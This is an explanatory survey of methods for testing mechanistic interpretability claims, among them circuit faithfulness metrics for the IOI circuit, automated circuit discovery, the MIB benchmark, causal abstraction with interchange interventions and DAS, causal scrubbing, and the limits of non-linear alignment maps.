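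One way to do the task is to list the names in the sentence, cross out the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which normally help continue a repeated sequence like "Mr Dursley", work with previous token heads to supply the same signal in another way. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

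The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to particular routes between components. For each head, they replaced only the signal it sends directly to the output with the signal it would send on a sentence about three unrelated people. If this changed the logit difference a lot, they treated the head as a candidate and then looked for the heads that feed into it. They ran separate tests of what the heads do. For example, when they passed a name through a name mover head's weights, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

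The circuit also includes heads that the three-step algorithm doesn't account for. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

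To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced each of the other heads' outputs with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They used averages because zeros gave noisy results. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, including that a name comes next, but loses which name it is. They left all the MLPs running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not enough by themselves.

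Let $F(M)$ be the full model's mean logit difference and $F(C)$ the mean when only the circuit $C$ is running normally. Faithfulness is the gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The full model's mean is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit's mean is about 3.10. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's performance.

The backup heads are a reason not to stop there. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3. An explanation that mentions only the first has a gap of zero, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. The omission appears when a researcher removes the first sub-circuit from both the explanation and the model, because the explanation then gives 0 and the model still gives 3. The completeness criterion generalises this test. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

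$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit with $K$ removed.

Minimality asks whether the circuit contains anything it doesn't need. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy again. If the circuit includes both of the identical sub-circuits, removing a part of one changes nothing until the other has gone.

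The IOI circuit passes a lenient minimality test, in which each component must change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or less than 0.04. The circuit meets the completeness criterion least well. Completeness is also harder to test, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. They then searched for sets that would produce a large gap, building the removed set $K$ by repeatedly adding the component that widened the gap most. This produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

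They also scored a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which means it recovered the model's performance to within 3%. By faithfulness alone, this circuit is a better explanation than the fuller one, even though it is missing known parts. Testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete, but the deliberate search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

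Evidence for the IOI circuit also comes from changing the input rather than removing parts of the network. If the model works by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should make it err more often. The researchers put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence named John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length doesn't explain the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

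### How the score depends on the test

Someone else could have tested the same 26 heads in a slightly different way. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or into neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection
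- what value to put in
- at which token positions to do it
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

The choice between removing whole outputs and removing connections matters for the IOI circuit. Its discoverers described the circuit as a set of connections, called edges, but tested it by removing whole heads. This test leaves intact every connection between two of the circuit's heads, including those the explanation doesn't mention. Miller and colleagues changed this and other details of the test, with the following effects on the score.

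| Change to the test of the IOI circuit | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Remove connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
| Use the value from one three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only when removing whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
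| Average over a larger set of three-name sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The test that best represents the original hypothesis, using the connections and token positions its discoverers specified, gives a median well over 100%.

A score over 100% means that the circuit has a larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit omits components that lower the logit difference. If some heads add a total of 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1, the full model's logit difference is 4. A circuit with only the heads that add to it has a logit difference of 5 and scores 125%. The extra 25 percentage points show that the circuit is missing part of what the model does.

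An average can hide such errors. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both add up to 4.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average logit difference, even though it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second. Averaging those two percentages instead gives 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A ratio can easily get that high if the model's own logit difference is close to zero. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

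Other circuits were just as sensitive. One study had traced how Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside that circuit with its average value, accuracy was much higher than when they used values from a prompt about a different athlete. Using the other athlete's values gave 0% accuracy, worse than guessing, because that athlete always played a different sport and the substituted values pointed to the wrong answer. The original study only aimed to locate where recall happens, so this result doesn't refute it. A third circuit, which completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model, lost much of its score when the test restricted it to the token positions in its description. The circuit evidently also relies heavily on positions that the description left out.

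Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if the explanation names connections, the test should remove connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Replacing activations with zeros destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to work that out as well. Replacing them with averages over sentences that all call for a name supplies that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until someone also specifies the ablation and the metric. The 87% measures 26 heads together with a particular replacement for the others, so a different circuit's 90% may come from an easier test.

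### Ranking and pruning connections

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), treats the model as a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted prompt and measures the change in the output, usually with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

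Testing tens of thousands of connections one by one is slow, even in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all the effects together. Let $a_u$ be the output of component $u$, $x_v$ the input to a later component $v$, and $m$ the metric, such as the logit difference. The score of the connection between them is

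$$\left|\,(a_u^{\text{corrupt}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\,\right|$$

which is how far the signal would move, multiplied by how steeply the metric responds to a small movement. The algorithm then sorts the connections by score and keeps the top $k$. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the slopes.

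The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly. If the logit difference stays the same until a signal has lost half its strength and then collapses, the slope at full strength is zero, so the connection gets a score of zero even though the model depends on it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original output always has this problem. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum for the unchanged model, and every slope there is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use other metrics, such as the logit difference. A later version of the method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input, which would detect the collapse.

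Redundancy is a problem for both algorithms. When either of two connections would be enough, a method that scores each separately could rank both near the bottom. ACDC would delete the first one it reached and keep the second, because removing both would change the output, so its circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's circuits with ones that people had found by hand, and report that it recovers most of their structure. This is encouraging, but the hand-found circuits are a questionable standard. The IOI circuit fails the hardest completeness test, so its discoverers may have missed real connections, and the comparison counts it as a mistake if an algorithm finds one. The methods also differed slightly. The people who found the IOI circuit ablated with averages and treated MLPs as part of the wiring between heads, while ACDC substitutes values from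 a single corrupted prompt and can include or delete an MLP like any other component.

### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can instead build a network whose circuit is known from the start. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues, introduces a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a small transformer. One such network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of x's so far. For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Because the weights are compiled from a known program, it should be easy to list the connections that a discovery algorithm ought to find.

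Even here, researchers have disagreed about which circuit is correct. In the letter-counting network, one connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every string, so copying in the signal from another string changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero erases the position and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in the correct circuit, but their search used values from other strings, which could never reveal it. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the search, and adapted two rival algorithms to work on connections too. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits of both networks tested without error, so the earlier failures had come from how the correct circuit was defined.

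Compiled networks are not very realistic, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, trains networks to implement Tracr's circuits, which gives 86 small transformers with known circuits. On these, ACDC did substantially better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network it can switch off, but its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-IG.

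Each of these networks is very small and does only one task, whereas a language model's heads take part in many. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a language model. *InterpBench* argues that failure is more informative, because a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network won't give faithful results in a large one. That is reasonable, but at least one result fits it poorly. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network to do the IOI task with a known circuit, and measured how well different methods ranked its connections. Their measure (the area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Patching every connection without approximation scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings. The same method was among the best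 on the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method's results are uneven partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. The two tests also measure different things. The first compares the connections a method finds with an answer key. Nobody has an answer key for GPT-2 small, so the second checks only whether the circuit's outputs match the model's. A method could therefore do well on the second test while finding the wrong connections.

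### One curve, two areas

The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes the prompts, the replacement values and the metric, so that differences in score come from the methods being compared. It covers the IOI task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The replacement values always come from a paired prompt, which usually has a different answer.

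The benchmark scores a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ within a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. If the logit difference is 3 in the full network, 2 with the circuit alone and −1 with nothing left, then $f = (2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ gives the bottom of the scale a fixed meaning. A circuit that does no better than having no circuit at all gets 0, and one that matches the full network gets 1.

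A bigger circuit usually scores higher, and the full network gets a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues therefore ask each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and plot $f$ against the share of connections $k$. They summarise the curve with two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

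The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. Both metrics were introduced because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help with a task, while others wanted to find everything that affects the outcome, including components that make the answer worse.

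The two areas can favour different methods. For example, if a network's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference, its suppressing ones subtract 3, and the logit difference is 0 with everything removed, then the full network's logit difference is 3. Method A keeps half the network's connections, with the helpful components included and the suppressing ones left out, so $f = 6/3 = 2$. Method B also keeps half the connections but includes both kinds of component, so $f = 3/3 = 1$. The areas below are calculated by joining the values at the three sizes with straight lines, separately for $f$ and $|1-f|$.

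| | $f$ at 0% | $f$ at 50% | $f$ at 100% | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Method A scores better on CPR and method B on CMD. Someone who wants to know which components push the model towards its answer could sensibly prefer A. But an explanation of how the model arrives at a logit difference of 3 has to include the suppressing components, and only B's circuit includes them.

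Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.75 in the benchmark, the same as method A. A random half of the connections is almost useless, so $f$ stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the network, and then rises to 1 at the full network. The first half of the range contributes 0.5 to the CMD and the second half 0.25. That second half consists of circuits with more than half of the connections, which are too large to count as explanations. Circuits with up to 2% of the connections, or about 640 in GPT-2 small, can add only about 0.02 to the CMD unless $f$ goes below 0 or above 2. The areas are a fair way to compare rankings of connections, but they depend very little on the circuits that are small enough for a person to study.

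### Which methods led

A version of EAP-IG that takes its intermediate points between the two inputs performed best on average in Mueller and colleagues' comparison. On the IOI task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four language models. Its CPR on that task reached 3.20 in Gemma 2, meaning that the preference for the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes, was about three times as strong in its circuits as in the full model. Plain edge attribution patching and a few other methods performed nearly as well.

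Exact patching did not always score best, although the faster methods only approximate it. Its CMD on the IOI task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues point out that exact patching was run on fewer examples, and that it measures the effect of changing one connection while the others stay fixed. A circuit test changes thousands of connections at once, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

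The choice of replacement value also had a large effect. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used values from the paired prompt and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also tests with values from the paired prompt. They add that these values isolate the difference between the two prompts more precisely. But a benchmark that tested with averages might well have reversed the ranking, so this gap is not good evidence that one kind of search finds more of the model's mechanism.

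A few months later, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores. Because a connection's estimated effect can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, they discarded connections whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive effects. Mondorf and colleagues had the best CPR scores, using a hybrid that averages the rankings of four methods. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the hybrid had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the leading version of EAP-IG.

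The improvements in CMD were much smaller. On the same task, Nikankin and colleagues got 0.02 where EAP-IG got 0.03, and because the scores are rounded, the real difference could be almost nothing. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, their method did far worse than EAP-IG, with 0.45 against 0.14. Mondorf and colleagues entered only three combinations of task and model. So the competition produced some promising techniques, but no method that we should expect to be best on a new task.

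Neither area measures completeness. Mueller and colleagues explain that it can't be computed in a reasonable time unless researchers already know which components matter. Some researchers have instead removed the circuit and checked that the rest of the model fails. But it is easy to make a model fail. Removing only the name movers and their backups might ruin performance on the IOI task even if the explanation had missed every other head, and the check wouldn't reveal the missing heads. So the benchmark covers completeness only in its one network with a known circuit, where a method loses points for every real connection it ranks too low.

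Michael Hanna, who has worked on both EAP-IG and the benchmark, argues in *Fellowship Proposal* that removing everything else is a poor test for circuits made of SAE latents. A diagram of a dozen latents may correctly show which grammatical ideas affect the next word, but the model can't produce that word with only those latents active. The diagram would then score near zero because of how much it leaves out. Researchers therefore often change one latent at a time and check whether the output shifts as they would expect from its label. Hanna considers this a valid test of a circuit but says each study still does it differently.

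## Testing whether the network runs the stated algorithm

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small and described them as finding the name that appears twice, then copying the other one. Switching off the rest of the network tests the choice of heads but not this description, because the score would still be 87% if the description were wrong. To test the description, researchers have to state what value the network should hold at each step, change that value, and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

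### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a more complicated system. Scientists have used it to analyse weather patterns and brains. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to suit neural networks.

The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of named variables, with a rule for calculating each one from the others. They also need an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable and translates the group's activations into the variable's value. Some neurons may not be assigned to any variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

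Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher thinks it first calculates $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and that a group of neurons holds $S$. They run the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and on a source input (4, 5, 10). Then they run the base input again, but with that group's activations copied from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the group now holds 9 instead of 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

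This is an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with an exact prediction attached, and the prediction rules out many rival explanations:

| What the neurons actually hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $y + z$ | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| $z$ alone | 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

A network of any of these kinds could add perfectly, so its accuracy on ordinary sums wouldn't distinguish them.

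Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\,\right]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs of the $i$-th swap, $N$ and $A$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after that swap, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the predicted sum on 870 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 87%.

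The choice of swaps matters because some swaps give the same output under different algorithms. With 4, 5, 6 as the source input, a network that stores $x + y$ outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and a network that stores $y + z$ outputs 1 + 11 = 12. This happens with any source in which $x$ and $z$ differ from their base values by the same amount, and a researcher who used only such sources could get an IIA of 100% for the wrong algorithm. Geiger and colleagues note that in the extreme case where the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

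Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that such a score is an average over a chosen distribution of swaps, so changing the distribution changes which claim is tested. One common way to generate swaps is to swap each variable independently with a fixed probability. If the algorithm has two variables and the probability is 10%, then 81% of the tests swap neither variable. A network that gets every ordinary input right but fails every test that includes a swap would score 81%, compared with 25% if the probability were 50%.

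When a task is small enough, researchers can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for the right pair, then compares them. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, or 531,441 if each variable takes its value from a separate source. The researchers built a small network by hand to run this algorithm, with four neurons for each variable, and confirmed by computer that it agrees with the algorithm in every case.

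### Learning where the network keeps a variable

Nobody knows in advance which neurons hold a variable in a trained network. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an early introduction to the method from Stanford AI Lab, acknowledges that the researchers had to decide which alignments to test, and that testing the wrong ones could make them miss a structure that is there. A variable may also be spread over many neurons that hold other variables too, in which case no group of neurons is the right one.

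Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs as coordinates on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The neurons are at 0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and at 1.28 and 0.60 on (1, 1). The output rule tilts the axes back, adds the two coordinates, and gives "yes" only if the total is 2. If a researcher tries to change the first input from 0 to 1 by copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run, the answer should change to "yes". But the neurons are then at 1.28 and 0.94, which gives a total of 2.20, so the answer stays "no". If the researcher tilts the axes back before swapping, each input has its own coordinate, and copying the first coordinate gives exactly (1, 1), so the answer changes to "yes".

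Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by training. The researcher picks a layer with $d$ neurons and decides how many dimensions, $k$, the variable should take up. An orthogonal matrix $W$, which can rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them, gives the activations new coordinates. A swap replaces the first $k$ of these coordinates and then rotates back:

$$h' = W^\top \begin{bmatrix} (W h_{\text{source}})_{1:k} \\ (W h_{\text{base}})_{k+1:d} \end{bmatrix}$$

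The network then finishes its calculation from $h'$. The training data consist of many pairs of inputs, each with the output the algorithm predicts after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ to make the network's outputs match those predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out pairs.

On hierarchical equality, DAS can find a rotation under which the obvious algorithm is an abstraction of a trained network, even though inspecting the network's weights gives no hint of this. This is much better than guessing at groups of neurons, but the training favors any rotation that makes the hypothesis hold. Testing on new pairs shows that the rotation works beyond its training data, but not whether the network uses those directions without intervention.

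### Resampling whatever shouldn't matter

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Researchers can also test predictions that certain changes will have no effect. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, turned this idea into an algorithm in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

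A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head's output depends only on whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, then its output on one string with equal numbers should be able to replace its output on any other. Causal scrubbing replaces the head's output with one from a randomly chosen string that agrees on this property. It does the same for everything that feeds into the head, and replaces whatever is irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from arbitrary inputs. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces signals inside the circuit as well as outside it, whereas circuit tests replace only those outside.

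One test case in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers proposed that three heads pass the important information to the output. In their hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones.

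Suppose the input is the balanced string "(())". The string "())(" also passes the test that the first two heads perform, and "()))" passes the third head's test. A researcher can therefore replace the first two heads' outputs with their outputs on "())(" and the third head's output with its output on "()))". If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "balanced", even though neither of those strings is balanced.

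The score compares average losses. The loss is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, so lower is better:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the model's answers are randomly paired with the wrong questions. A share of 1 means the replacements did not raise the average loss.

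For the bracket model, the claim about the three heads recovered 93% of the performance. The researchers then added more detailed claims about where the heads get their information:

| Claims about the bracket model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same three heads, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
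| All of these together | 72% |

The fuller the description, the lower its score. Each claim permits more replacements, and each is slightly wrong, so the damage accumulates.

The other test case is induction, the continuing of repeated sequences, in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the textbook account, a second-layer head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. On passages of web text where induction was likely to help, a strict version of this account recovered 35%. A revised hypothesis allowed the head to compare up to three recent tokens instead of one, allowed more information from the first layer to reach it, and accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. This version recovered 86%. The metric improved the explanation by revealing that the textbook account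 had omitted most of what the head was using.

These percentages are easy to misread because shuffled answers are a very low standard. Suppose a bracket model is almost always right and very confident, so its loss is close to 0, and its loss with shuffled answers is 4. A useless model that gave every string a 50% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.69 and would recover (0.69 − 4) / (0 − 4), or about 83%. The percentages are therefore best used to compare hypotheses about one model on one dataset.

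Causal scrubbing can also fail to reject hypotheses that are false or nearly empty:

- A hypothesis that calls everything relevant permits no replacements, so it always recovers 100%. Revisions that let more information through, as in the induction example, move partway towards this.
- The test depends only on which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the neurons in the addition network hold $x + y$, the false claim that they hold $(x + y)^2$ permits exactly the same replacements, because positive numbers with the same sum have the same squared sum.
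- Errors can cancel in the average loss, as they can in the average score of a circuit.
- A mechanism that matters on one input in 10,000 has almost no effect on the average, so a hypothesis can deny its existence at little cost.

Interchange interventions also can't establish which label is best, since both $x + y$ and its square predict an output of 12 in the earlier example. They can establish which distinctions between inputs the neurons preserve and how those distinctions affect the answer.

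### A pathway that is normally silent

A swap can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction in the activations instead of a whole component. An example is a network that uses three hidden neurons to output its input. The output is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by a weight.

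| Neuron | On input 1 | On input 5 | Weight in the output | On input 1 after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Output** | **1** | **5** | | **5** |

Normally, neuron C alone determines the output. Neuron A carries the input but has no effect on the output, and neuron B could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along A and B, copying its value from input 5 into the run on input 1. The copied value is larger because A is larger on input 5, and the patch spreads the difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each. B is now active, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

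So the patch succeeds completely, although the direction includes no part of neuron C. Patching A or B alone changes nothing, because the output doesn't depend on A, and B is zero on both inputs. Patching along a direction that combines them works because the difference in A then changes B, which affects the output. DAS is good at finding such combinations because it searches for whatever direction produces the predicted outputs.

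Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, on the IOI task and in factual recall. They connect it to the older puzzle of why researchers can often make a model assert a new fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store the old one. A normally inactive pathway would explain this.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, replied in January 2024. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because sensible explanations meet it, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reply also argues that whether something counts as an illusion depends on which definition of causation one uses.

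That seems right. Patching along the direction through A and B reliably sets the output, so it can control the network. But the direction gives a wrong account of how the network copies its input on an ordinary run, because B is never active then. Mechanistic explanations are mostly meant to describe ordinary runs, so whoever proposes a direction should have to show that the network uses it on them. A researcher can test this by patching the parts of the direction separately, as above, or by checking whether the patched activations lie within the range that real inputs produce, which neuron B's value of 2 does not. Wu and colleagues' objection that the definition of an illusion is too broad is still a good reason not to treat one such check as decisive, since real variables in a large network are rarely as neatly separated as A, B and C.

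### When the map does the computing

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A variable could be stored in some curved or tangled way that a rotation can't straighten out, so it might seem better to allow any reversible map from activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that this makes the test almost meaningless. Under five conditions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that does the task:

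- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
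- The network does the task correctly.

In the addition example, a sufficiently complicated map can give perfect IIA even if the network looks up every sum in a stored table and never calculates $x + y$. The activations lose no information about the input, so the map can recover the input 1, 2, 3 from them. It writes 3 into a coordinate labelled $S$ and records the input in the others. A researcher then replaces the 3 with 9, the value from the source input. No real input gives $S = 9$ together with a record of 1, 2, 3, so the map can translate this combination back into unused activations for which the table returns 12. The swap succeeds because the map, not the network, did the addition.

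The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if one ignores rounding error. The condition about outputs can fail because, in some networks, there are words that no final activation would make the top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with reversible neural networks of varying size. They first tested hierarchical equality, where guessing gives an IIA of about 50%. With rotations, the IIA of the obvious algorithm fell sharply by the third layer of a trained network, which would usually suggest that the variables are no longer there. With a more powerful reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached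 more than 80% even when the network being studied had random weights.

They then turned to the IOI task and to Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second mention of the names keeps their original order or reverses it. With the powerful map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, so the same score for a trained model would not be evidence that it runs the algorithm. The untrained models can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task correctly. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before it.

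One algorithm's IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first of the four items in the hierarchical equality task and calculates everything else in one step. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it could not get above 55% even on its training data. The map needed for this algorithm was apparently too complicated for a network of that size to learn. In practice, then, the claim about "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that the map has the capacity to impose.

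### Limiting the map

The simplest response is to go back to rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the IOI task after about 3,000 training steps, the IIA with a rotation rises roughly as the model's accuracy does. The IIA with the largest non-linear map is nearly perfect throughout training. The rotation therefore seems to detect something that the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. They also note that a rotation sometimes gets an IIA above the model's accuracy, so the rotation may itself be learning part of the task.

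There is also some evidence that rotations are enough for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly. Some variables, such as the days of the week, need several dimensions. The days lie on a circle, and a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it. The known exceptions come from smaller networks with narrow training. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols store them in layers like an onion's, which no rotation can separate. A model trained on the board game Othello also seemed to store the board non-linearly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later recovered it with a linear probe by labelling each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

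The Othello case is encouraging because it suggests that when a variable seems to be represented non-linearly, researchers may only have chosen the wrong variable to look for. But the lack of known exceptions in large models is weaker evidence than it seems, because most researchers have searched with linear methods. These would miss a non-linear variable or find only its linear part.

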